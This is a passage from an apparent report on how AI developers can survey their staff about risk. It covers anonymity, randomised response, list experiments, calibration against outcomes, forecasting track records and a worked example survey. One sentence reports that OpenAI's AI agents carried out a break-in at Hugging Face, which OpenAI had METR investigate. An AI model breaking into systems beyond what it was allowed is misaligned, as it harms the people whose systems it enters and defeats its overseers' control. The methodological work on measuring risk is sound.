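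Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reported that Hubinger considered current risks low and that his 10% figure applied to a future without proper safeguards. Axios gave the figure without that condition. Fortune (2026) compared it with AI Impacts' loss-of-control question, which also had a median of 10% in the 2022 survey, so a figure of that size is not unique to one company's culture. But that question set no deadline, and a 10% risk within a decade is a much stronger claim than a 10% risk at any time.

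Commercial interests don't always favour low answers. Sceptics among Field's interviewees pointed out that companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate what their models can do. An engineer under that influence would overrate a model's abilities and underrate its dangers. A question such as whether a model could replace a junior researcher concerns both its abilities and its dangers.

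### A room that expects a high number

A poll at Harvard in March 2026 shows how quickly answers can change. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk on why advanced AI could kill everyone, and the moderator, Greg Kestin, then raised counterarguments in a discussion. The audience answered the same anonymous questions before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) analyses the 89 whose two sets of answers could be matched.

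Respondents chose a band for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% |

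Kestin and Soares interpret the raised estimates as people changing their minds, partly because the people who gave them also tended to become more confident. They acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to report a higher risk after such a talk, even anonymously. The table fits both explanations, because newcomers have the most to learn and also the most reason to conform. Both explanations would also fit a rise in a new employee's estimate during their first months at a company where people talk about danger every week.

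The difference affects which protection to choose, because anonymity would not restore people's earlier answers if the talk had changed what they believed.

### Who isn't in the sample

The Harvard audience put the risk at about 50% before the talk began, ten times the median in AI Impacts' survey. The questions were worded differently, but people who choose to attend such an event are also not typical. Staff surveys have the same selection problem, though it is harder to see.

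Survey results can mislead when some staff decline to answer or have already left. If a company invites 100 staff, 60 answer, and 12 put a risk above 10%, the company can report 20%. The share among all 100 could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the other 40 would put the risk that high, to 52%, if all of them would. If 30 of 100 employees are worried and half of those 30 resign, a survey of the remaining 85 will find 18% worried, although nobody changed their mind. Coxon, for example, would not be in Anthropic's next survey, so companies should ask departing staff the same questions.

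The third group fears being identified, and removing names doesn't always protect them. Suppose a team of five reports an average estimate of 4%. A sixth person joins, the others keep their answers, and the average rises to 12%. Anyone on the team can work out that the newcomer's estimate was 6 × 12 − 5 × 4 = 52%. A company can prevent this by withholding results for small groups and by not publishing averages for two groups that differ by only a few people.

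Nearly a quarter of the signatories to *Pacing the Frontier*, a staff statement published in July 2026, withheld their names. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei had signed it and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, yet 267 of the 1,134 signatories were anonymous when akrolsmir (2026) copied the public list on 28 July. At least one of the anonymous signatories worked at Anthropic.

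The list doesn't give the signatories' reasons. Some may have feared their managers, and others may have feared online abuse or a future employer's reaction. People may also have signed before they knew their company would approve.

It is even harder to interpret the views of people who did not sign, since they may have disagreed, feared the consequences or never seen the statement. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi quotes estimates that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by that evening, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, using LinkedIn for the staff totals. A signature also isn't a risk estimate, because the statement asked only for preparation, and someone who put the danger at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both sign.

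### Confidentiality and anonymity

In a confidential survey, the people running it know who gave which answer and promise not to tell. That promise doesn't help an employee who is worried about the survey team itself. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) ran a confidential survey of national security professionals about AI in 2026, publishing only combined figures and a few unattributed quotations. Anthropic's February survey was at most confidential, since the company could contact the five people whose answers implied more risk.

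Anonymity means that nobody can link the answers to a person. Ong and Weiss (2000), in *The Impact of Anonymity on Responses to Sensitive Questions*, gave students an opportunity to cheat and later asked whether they had. Among those who had cheated, 25% of students promised confidentiality admitted it, compared with 74% of those who answered anonymously. Cheating is a clearer offence than giving an unpopular forecast, so the gap between confidential and anonymous answers would probably be smaller in a risk survey.

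Anonymity can also make answers less accurate. In three studies of students (Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues, 2012, *Complete Anonymity Compromises the Accuracy of Self-Reports*), it sometimes increased embarrassing admissions but consistently reduced accuracy, apparently because respondents who can't be held to account take less care. Estimating the chance of a catastrophe is hard enough that carelessness could distort answers as much as fear does. Asking for a sentence of reasoning may restore some effort, although a distinctive argument can identify its author in a small team.

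### Collection by an outside body

An outside body can collect the answers and give the employer only totals. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) runs an anonymous survey of employees at six AI developers about raising concerns and what stops people from doing so. Coventry University's ethics board approved the survey. Every question is optional, including the one that asks for the employer's name, and AIWI asks people on a work computer to switch to a personal device and a private network.

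The organisers still have to keep outsiders from posing as staff. AIWI uses recruitment links, questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and checks for odd patterns in how people complete the form. These checks make anonymity harder to protect. AIWI promises to collect no metadata but also lists monitoring of "metadata on survey completion" among its checks, and employees worried about being identified would want an explanation.

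Respondents may also adjust their answers to suit the organization collecting them. AIWI campaigns for employee protections, so some may assume it wants to hear about problems. A university or a polling firm with no position on AI would avoid this, but would know less about which questions to ask.

Korbak, one of the staff OpenAI dismissed, says he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents at the AI hub Hugging Face. OpenAI gave no reason more specific than its policies on sensitive information. When an outsider asks employees for a risk estimate on an unreleased model, they can't easily tell whether the percentage itself is sensitive. Written permission from the employer, listing what staff may disclose and to whom, would remove that doubt.

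### Randomised response

All the protections so far require respondents to trust someone. In *Randomized Response* (1965), the statistician Stanley Warner proposed removing that need by letting chance decide some of the answers, so that no single answer reveals what the respondent thinks.

In a common later version, a company asks 100 staff whether they think the chance of a deadly attack using its model within three years is above 10%. Each person privately tosses a coin. On heads, they answer truthfully. On tails, they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails, whatever they think. Half of the staff therefore answer truthfully, a quarter say yes on instruction and a quarter say no. If π is the share who really think the chance is above 10%, then

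share of yes answers = 0.25 + 0.5 × π

If 40% say yes, π = (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 30%. The company learns the share without learning who is in it.

Randomised response gives less precise estimates than a direct question answered honestly. With 100 respondents, its standard error here is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100) / 0.5, or about 9.8 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be from 11% to 49%. If 100 people answered a direct question honestly and 30% said yes, the standard error would be √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or about 4.6 points. Randomised response would need about 460 people to match that.

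The protection is also incomplete. Of the 40 people who say yes, on average 22.5 are worried: 15 who answered truthfully and 7.5 who said yes because of the coin toss. A manager who sees a yes can therefore raise the estimated chance that the person is worried from 30% to 56%. If the company repeats the survey every month with new coin tosses, someone who says yes five times in a row has about a 99% chance of being worried, so the method suits a single survey better than a monthly one.

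Randomized response is nearly useless with 16 people. Even if nobody is worried, the coin flips produce four yes answers on average, and there is a 40% chance of fewer than four, which makes the estimated share of worried people negative.

### Refused instructions and false admissions

The arithmetic also assumes that people follow the coin. If 10 of the 25 people told to say yes are too reluctant to do so, the yes answers fall from 40 to 30, and the estimate falls from 30% to 10%. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018) found this reluctance across nine experiments in *When and Why Randomized Response Techniques (Fail to) Elicit the Truth*. Respondents worried that others would take an innocent yes for an admission, and the method often produced lower estimates than a direct question, sometimes negative ones.

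Carelessness has the opposite effect. If nobody is worried but 20 of the 100 staff ignore the instructions and tick yes or no at random, 30% will say yes on average, and the company will conclude that 10% are worried.

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Höglinger and Jann (2018) had 6,505 people play online dice games in which cheating was possible, asked whether they had cheated, and checked individual answers against what the players had done. None of the randomised methods they tried was more accurate overall than asking directly. One was the crosswise model, in which a respondent considers the sensitive question together with a harmless one, such as whether their mother was born in January or February, and reports only whether the two answers are the same. It caught more of the cheats but also wrongly classed a noticeable number of honest players as cheats.

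Most earlier studies missed false admissions because they assumed that a higher estimate of bad behaviour was a more accurate one. Höglinger and Diekmann (2017) showed this in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research* by asking about traits that almost nobody has. The crosswise model overestimated how many respondents had them.

Some evidence favours randomised response. *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* (Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, 2016) compared several methods with the official count from Mississippi's 2011 vote on an anti-abortion measure. Direct questions substantially underestimated the vote against the measure, and randomised response was among the methods that came closest to the count. At an AI developer, it is less clear which answer is embarrassing. A release manager may refuse to say yes when the coin toss requires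 it, and a safety researcher may refuse to say no, so the error could go in either direction.

### List experiments

A list experiment estimates how many staff hold a sensitive view without asking anyone to state it. The company randomly divides 100 staff into two groups of 50. Each person in the first group sees four unrelated statements, such as "I cycle to work", and reports only how many are true. The second group does the same with a fifth statement added: "I think the chance of a deadly attack using our model within three years is above 10%". If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.3, the difference of 0.3 implies that 30% hold the sensitive view.

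Nobody has to give a false answer, which makes the method easier to accept than randomised response. But anyone for whom all five statements are true has to write 5, which reveals their view. The harmless statements also add a lot of noise. The table assumes that each harmless statement is true of half the staff, independently of the others.

| Method, with 100 staff | Standard error | Staff needed to match the direct question |
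|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 4.6 points | 100 |
| Randomised response | 9.8 points | About 460 |
| List experiment | 21 points | About 2,100 |

Respondents to list experiments also miscount. Kuhn and Vivyan (2022), in *The Misreporting Trade-Off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice*, ran list experiments about voting in two countries and checked the answers against whether people had voted. People with nothing to hide made enough mistakes that asking directly produced less error overall, even though some people lied.

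### How much lying justifies the noise

A company should use randomised response only if pressure on its staff would add more error to a direct question than the coin toss adds to randomised response. With 100 staff and a true share of 30%, the two methods have about equal total error when pressure shifts the direct estimate by nine percentage points. If the shift is smaller, asking directly is more accurate, even if some people lie. A list experiment matches the accuracy of a direct question when the shift is about 20 points.

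*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) compares three decades of list experiments with direct questions. The distortion in direct answers was typically under ten percentage points, and close to zero on some topics. If staff at AI developers respond similarly, an anonymous direct question from an outside body is usually better than a list experiment for a survey of 100 people. They may respond differently, since few respondents in those experiments had a job or shares at stake.

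Randomised response would be more precise with a larger sample. With 1,000 respondents, its standard error is about three percentage points, and Anthropic and OpenAI each have several thousand employees. But most of them have never tested the unreleased model in question, so their answers would be candid but still guesses.

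## Checking estimates against outcomes

Finding out whether estimates are calibrated requires comparing them with what happened. Better question design can make answers more consistent and anonymity can make them more candid, but neither makes them accurate. If 16 engineers all put a risk at 1% on three different forms, the true risk may still be 10%.

In AI work, the self-estimates researchers have checked most thoroughly are about productivity, not risk. People should find it much easier to estimate how much AI has sped up their own recent work than to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

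### Developers who misjudged their own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial by METR. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Before each task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI tools, and a simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use the tools.

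| Estimate | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% shorter |
| Developers' belief after the trial | 20% shorter |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% shorter |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Measured effect | 19% longer |

After the trial, the developers' estimate of AI's effect on their task times was wrong by about 40 percentage points, although they had just worked both with and without it. Their forecasts of task times correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, so they could tell long tasks from short ones even though they got the direction of AI's effect wrong. Staff might similarly rank risks correctly but badly misjudge their size.

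The trial covered early-2025 tools and large, mature projects that the developers knew well, so subtracting 40 points from every later self-estimate would be a mistake. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). The original developers now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

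METR considers the new data unreliable and thinks they probably understate the gain from AI. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and doesn't affect the others. The true saving is 25%. If the developer keeps back three of the five that AI speeds up, the measured saving is 2 × 50% / 7, or about 14%. Measuring outcomes therefore doesn't remove bias if participants choose which outcomes researchers see.

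### Speed, value and the lowest answers

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much they gained from AI in speed and in the value of their work. Speed meant how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI. A researcher who uses AI to build a dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but matters little to the project gains a lot of speed but hardly any value.

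In METR's survey, the median estimate of AI's effect was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times on three questions about value. METR intended two of the value questions to be roughly equivalent, but the answers differed noticeably. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people and different quantities, so their results don't contradict each other, but a survey alone can't show whether respondents remembered correctly.

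METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR offers four explanations. Its staff know about the earlier trial, so they may have corrected their estimates towards the truth, or corrected too far. They may do different kinds of work, or be less able to switch to tasks where AI helps most. METR weakly favours the first explanation. Its staff may also have felt they were expected to give low answers, since METR is known for finding that people overestimate AI. Only measuring their actual gains could show which explanation is right.

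METR examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see public results of the work in two cases, and was confident that both people had overstated the gain. It suspected overstatement in two more cases. In another, the agents did seem to be doing an impressive amount of work, and METR had too little information to judge the last two. A company could easily check extreme answers against the work itself in this way. But METR examined only high answers, so the check could only lower the estimates. The same was true of Anthropic's follow-up with the five employees who had implied more risk.

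### What a fourfold gain could mean

Anthropic reported a typical self-estimated productivity gain of about four times from Mythos Preview. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt complained that nobody outside the company knew what the question was or how seriously people answered it. A fourfold gain could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. A much stronger reading is that the company would do equally well without AI if everyone worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking.

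Greenblatt worked out what the stronger claim would imply. In this rough model, research speeds up by the gain in labour raised to the power 0.55, because computing power limits the rest, and research accounts for two thirds of AI progress. Overall progress would then be

(2/3) × 4^0.55 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

times as fast. A labour gain of 5.3 times would double it, and doubling is the threshold in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic had written that doubling would take a gain roughly ten times larger than it observed, or about 40 times. The same survey result could therefore mean that the threshold was close or far away, depending on the definition. Greenblatt's own guess for the labour gain was about 1.55 times.

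Another approach is to look at output. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic model implies that total output grew by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. If AI-written code is 1.83 times as long for the same function, the amount of code grew by a factor of only 4.4 after adjusting for length, and the output factor falls to about 2.1. Kwa's central estimate was 2.5, though others at METR disagree.

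Kwa's method doesn't rely on anyone's impression of their own productivity, but it requires a guess about how much of their time researchers used to spend coding. The model gives 1.9 if that share was 30% and 4.3 if it was 70%, so the calculation can't rule out the self-reported figure.

METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic estimated that the pace of progress had increased by a factor of about two, and tentatively attributed around 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica notes that the factor falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Because the factor measures the pace of progress, it can't confirm or refute a fourfold gain in one person's work.

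### How forecasts of AI progress turned out

Forecasts of dated events are closer to risk estimates because they have a definite answer. Epoch AI analysed forecasts of AI's progress in 2025 by 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
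| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on some benchmarks and badly on revenue. A correction that raised all their forecasts would have improved those for revenue and cybersecurity but worsened the one for public concern.

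They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score (average squared error) for these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three related questions are too few to judge anyone by. Choosing outcomes that a company controls is also a problem, because the company can change what it rates. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, from its framework, so nobody can score that forecast.

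The 2022 extinction tournament also included short-term questions, and 38 of its 172 questions now have known answers. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes and domain experts gave 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6%. AI did reach that level. Across all subjects, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the typical individual did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change.

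More recent forecasters have also underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of the year, up from 1.5 hours. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed.

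### An eightfold disagreement with no outcome

In the same 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median domain expert put it at 3%. Four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments, did not materially change either group's estimate (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

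Waiting until 2030 won't settle the disagreement either. If each group's risk is spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, humanity's chance of surviving until 2030 is 99.96% by the superforecasters' estimate and 99.7% by the experts'. After eight years without extinction, someone who began by thinking the two groups equally likely to be right would give the superforecasters only a 50.07% chance of being right.

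The experts' better record on AI benchmarks does not necessarily make their risk estimate more accurate, because forecasting how fast AI improves is different from forecasting what it will do to people. Participants' accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risk.

### Test questions and honest scores

Current methods for modelling AI risk mostly check experts against each other. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) scored experts by how closely their estimates followed the consensus, so an expert who was right when the others were wrong would have scored badly. This check can still catch careless answers, such as one expert's identical estimates for easy and hard tasks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adds simple calibration exercises and superforecasters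 who question the experts' reasoning. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes calibration against real outcomes as a key unresolved challenge.

A company can start by adding survey questions whose answers will be known within a few months. An engineer might estimate the chance that the next model will pass a given security test by March, or that outside testers will find a way around a new safeguard within 30 days of release. These questions should use the same answer format as the risk question. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, advise against general-knowledge questions such as the population of Venice, because experts do no better on them than other people and their answers don't predict performance in their own field. Forthcoming reports and unpublished data are good sources of questions, since the experts can't look up the answers.

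The score must also reward honesty, as the Brier score does, but small changes can spoil this property. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) analyses a platform score that averages each person's penalty over the time a question stays open. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening in the first half of the year and no chance afterwards. If it happens, the question closes, and a forecaster who wrote x has a penalty of (1 − x)². If it doesn't happen, the forecaster writes 0% for the second half of the year, which halves the average penalty to x²/2. The expected penalty is

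0.6 × (1 − x)² + 0.4 × x²/2

which is lowest at x = 75%, so the forecaster gains by exaggerating. Becker and colleagues admit to a milder flaw in their payments to experts, which could not fall below zero. A floor like this makes bold guesses cheaper, because a wildly wrong answer costs no more than a moderately wrong one.

### Cooke's performance weights

Once a company has test results, it can give more weight to the people who did well. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known method, called the classical model. Experts give three numbers for each quantity: a median, a value they think has a 5% chance of being too high, and one they think has a 5% chance of being too low. The outer two form a range that should contain the true value nine times in ten.

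If a well-calibrated engineer gives ten such ranges, on average one true value should fall outside its range. The probability of three or more misses is 7%, of four or more 1%, and of five or more 0.2%. Cooke uses a probability of this kind as a score for statistical accuracy. An expert's weight is this score multiplied by a second score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose accuracy score is below a cutoff get no weight.

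In an invented example, Priya has an accuracy score of 0.40 and an information score of 1, while Tom has 0.004 and 2. Multiplying each person's scores gives 0.40 for Priya and 0.008 for Tom, so Priya gets 98% of the weight and Tom gets 2%. If Priya puts the risk of a serious attack at 1% and Tom puts it at 10%, the weighted estimate is 1.2%, compared with a simple average of 5.5%. Tom's estimate barely affects the result because he gave a few wrong ranges on other questions, which is reasonable only if doing well on those questions predicts doing well on this one.

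Colson and Cooke report that in 33 studies only 87 of about 320 experts had an accuracy score above 0.05. In one study, nine experts estimated the damage that invasive species cause in the Great Lakes. They also answered 13 test questions about quantities such as fish catches, whose true values government agencies later published. Weighting the experts equally gave an accuracy score of 0.044, while weighting them by their performance on the test questions gave 0.93 but relied on only two of the nine.

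That comparison overstates how accurate the weights are, because it uses the same 13 questions to set and test them. Performance weighting loses some of its accuracy when researchers test it on questions they did not use to set the weights. Asking experts to rate each other seems to work worse. Their ratings correlate with experience and publication records but not with performance, so a company should not assume that senior staff are better calibrated.

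### A small recalibration

Recalibration keeps everyone's answers but corrects their shared error. Suppose staff have answered 100 test questions, each about a different event. They gave 10% to 50 of the events, and 10 of those (20%) happened. They gave 30% to the other 50, and 20 of those (40%) happened.

A common way to correct such answers is to fit a straight line to their log-odds, L, introduced earlier:

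corrected L = a + b × stated L

The two pairs of values give b = 0.73 and a = 0.21. A new answer of 20% has log-odds of −1.39, which becomes −0.80, or 31%. This correction is fairly safe because 20% lies between the two values the test covered.

An answer of 1% lies far outside the data used to fit the line. The log-odds line corrects it to 4.2%, while a straight line on the ordinary percentage scale fits the same data equally well but corrects it to 11%. Chance could also easily have made 7 of the first 50 events happen instead of 10, and the log-odds line would then correct 1% to only 1.3%.

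Many forecasters also move the average of a group's answers towards 0% or 100%, which they call extremising. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) cites a study in which this improved forecasts of international events. The reason for extremising is that people who know different things should be more confident together than each is alone. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example with a coin of unknown bias. Two people have each seen one toss come up heads, and each puts the chance of heads on the next toss at two thirds. Their combined estimate should stay at two thirds if they saw the same toss, but rise to three quarters if they saw different tosses.

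Colleagues at one company have usually seen much of the same evidence. Extremising their average, which means moving it further from 50%, would make a low risk estimate even lower without much new information to justify it. A safety team should therefore do this only if the group has been underconfident on the team's own test questions.

### From common events to rare ones

Test questions provide little evidence of whether people can tell a risk of 1 in 100 from a risk of 1 in 1,000. Suppose an engineer gives a probability of 0.1% to each of 100 independent events. If the engineer is right, there is a 90% chance that none of them happens. If the true probability is 1%, there is still a 37% chance that none does. Bringing that chance down to 5% takes about 300 events, far more than a staff survey can include. The Brier score doesn't help, because when an event fails to happen, the score for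 an answer of 1% is only 0.0001 worse than the score for an answer of 0.1%.

Forecasting rare events may also require a different skill. The rule that assumed no change did well in the 2022 tournament partly because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen. A forecaster can do well on such questions by expecting things to continue as before, but that does not help in judging how likely a disaster is. Karger and colleagues also found that people who were very worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, so short-run questions provide little evidence of whether their long-run forecasts are right.

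The lack of correlation between short-term accuracy and long-term beliefs does not prove that short-term and long-term forecasting skill are unrelated. The most and least accurate groups of experts and superforecasters differed in accuracy by only 0.18 standard deviations, which leaves little variation to correlate with long-term beliefs.

Questions about warning signs may help more than unrelated test questions. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. One group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the other put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. Suppose both groups agree that some event is ten times as likely if the world is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. If the event happens, the first group's estimate rises to 71%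 and the second's to 1.2%, so both estimates change but remain very far apart.

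## A complete survey design, worked through

Suppose a developer with 200 technical staff must decide in January 2027 whether to start building stronger safeguards against hacking. It wants to know how likely its staff think it is that one of its models will be able to take over an office network by the end of June. Before anyone answers, the company writes down that it will start the work if at least a third of respondents to either version of its main question give a final answer of 20% or more. The company and its results are invented.

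### The form

The survey is a split-ballot experiment with two versions of the main question. Everything else on the form is the same for everyone.

| Part | Wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Model capabilities survey, January 2027 | It favours no answer |
| Introduction | We are asking all 200 technical staff what our models will be able to do by 30 June 2027. The answers will help us decide which safeguards to prepare. A university team collects the forms and gives the company only totals. Please choose a code word so that the team can match your answers in two rounds. | Staff learn the purpose and stay anonymous |
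| Event | An outside lab tests our strongest model, released or not, every month. The event happens if, in any test up to 30 June 2027, the model takes full control of the lab's practice office network in at least 5 of 10 attempts, with no human help after the first instruction. | Anyone can check whether it happened |
| Main question, version A | What is the chance, from 0% to 100%, that this event will happen? You may use decimals. | 1% and 45% look different |
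| Main question, version B | What is the chance, from 0% to 100%, that this event will **not** happen? You may use decimals. | Only one thing changes |
| Confidence | Is this a reasonable estimate, or do you not know the chance? | It identifies a 50% that means "no idea" |
| Explanation | What is the main reason for your answer? | Colleagues can weigh it in the second round |
| Test questions | What is the chance that each of these four events will happen by 28 February? | The answers arrive soon enough to score |
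| Experience | About how many hours did you use our strongest model last month? | Readers can judge how well informed the answers are |

The four test events are:

1. The model takes control of the practice network at least once in the lab's February test.
2. Outside testers find a way around the company's new login safeguard.
3. Another developer's model beats the company's on the lab's public hacking test.
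4. The company receives a report of a security flaw that its own team rates critical.

A blank box suits this event because it is not very rare. For a one-in-a-million event, the company would add a probability ladder.

### Trying the form on six people

The company first tries the form on six former engineers who now do other jobs there and are not among the 200. Each thinks aloud while answering. One asks what happens if the lab never runs the test, so the company adds that the lab tests every month. Another asks whether unreleased models count. A third, who has version B, says the event is very unlikely and writes 5%, having missed the word "not", so the company puts that word in bold.

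A company that changes its form after a pilot should try it again on someone new, because fixing one problem can create another. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which six experts thought aloud about a scale for the severity of AI harms. The scale counted a loss of over $10 billion as catastrophic, but some harms already cost more than that each year. The team raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the next category down ending at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss fitted no category.

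*A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026), a guide for doctors planning trials in rare diseases, also recommends having two independent specialists review the questions. Review doesn't catch everything, though. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018), people forecast events on the Great Barrier Reef, and two of the 14 questions turned out to be ambiguous even though the agencies that collect the reef data had checked the wording.

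### Order and length

The main question comes before the test questions, because asking about the February test first would make people think about how close the model is to succeeding. Jiang and colleagues recommend opening with an unrelated practice question, such as the temperature at noon tomorrow, but the company leaves this out because its engineers are used to percentages and any number near the start could act as an anchor. The question about hours of use comes last, so that people who have barely used the model don't feel unqualified before they answer the others.

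The form should take about ten minutes. Many respondents to METR's 2026 survey of technical workers complained of fatigue, although METR paid about 70% of respondents an average of $200. METR put a shorter survey first on its list of improvements. Tired people also make mistakes that are hard to distinguish from opinions. METR gave each form points for signs of careless answering, such as work hours that added up to an impossible total, and removed the ten worst of 359 forms. The invented company writes a similar rule in advance and applies it to every form, because a team that decides case by case which forms to remove may find more fault with answers it dislikes.

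Saeri and colleagues filled in each expert's earlier answers in later rounds to save them effort. This makes keeping an old answer the easiest option, so an unchanged answer may reflect either conviction or fatigue. The invented company instead shows people their first answer in the second round but leaves the box for the new answer empty.

### How many people a second version needs

Suppose that 30% of staff who see one version put the chance at 20% or more, and 50% of those who see the other do. The sample-size formula given earlier assumes that both shares are near one half. For any two shares p₁ and p₂, the same 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about

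n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

respondents per version. For 30% and 50%, this is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.25) / 0.04, or about 90.

Two versions therefore need 180 answers, so 90% of the company's technical staff would have to reply. Outside surveys get far lower response rates. Saeri and colleagues got completed surveys from 20% of the experts whose invitations they could track, and METR from about 2% of the people it emailed. An employer should do much better, but even 70% would be good. That would give 70 people per version, which lowers the chance of detecting a 20-point difference to about 69% and makes the smallest reliably detectable difference about 23 points. With 20 people per version, the smallest reliably detectable difference is about 40 points.

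A smaller company can ask everyone both versions, at opposite ends of the form, with half the staff seeing each version first, and then compare each person's two answers. If 25% of people answer above the 20% line only on the second version and 5% only on the first, the difference is again 20 points, and about 57 people in total are enough to detect it. One drawback, mentioned earlier, is that people may remember their first answer and repeat it.

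With only 16 respondents, it is better to use one version, spend the time on the pilot and say that nobody has measured the effect of the wording.

### Private answers, shared reasons, private revision

The Delphi method pools a group's judgements without face-to-face discussion. Members answer privately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. RAND, the American research institute that created the method, designed these steps to limit the influence of dominant individuals and the pressure to conform.

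The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a version of Delphi with more discussion. Each person studies the question and answers alone, the group discusses why the answers differ, each person answers again alone, and the organiser combines the final answers mathematically. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* used it with nine cybersecurity experts. Its companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, stresses that experts need not reach a consensus or change their answers.

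Under IDEA, participants usually give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and their confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. This works well for quantities such as sea temperature. The invented company asks only for a best estimate, because the event it asks about will either happen or not, and nobody will be able to check whether a range of 5% to 20% contained the true chance.

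Discussion can correct misunderstandings. In the reef study, 76 people answered the first round and 58 stayed for the second. Of the 44 who changed a best estimate, 36 became more accurate overall. One predicted 60 crown-of-thorns starfish per two-minute survey of a reef, then corrected this to 0.6 after seeing the group's answers. The actual count was 0.14. Hemming and colleagues had no control group, so thinking again without discussion might have helped as much. Group averages also improved only slightly, because just one or two members of a group changed their answer to any given question.

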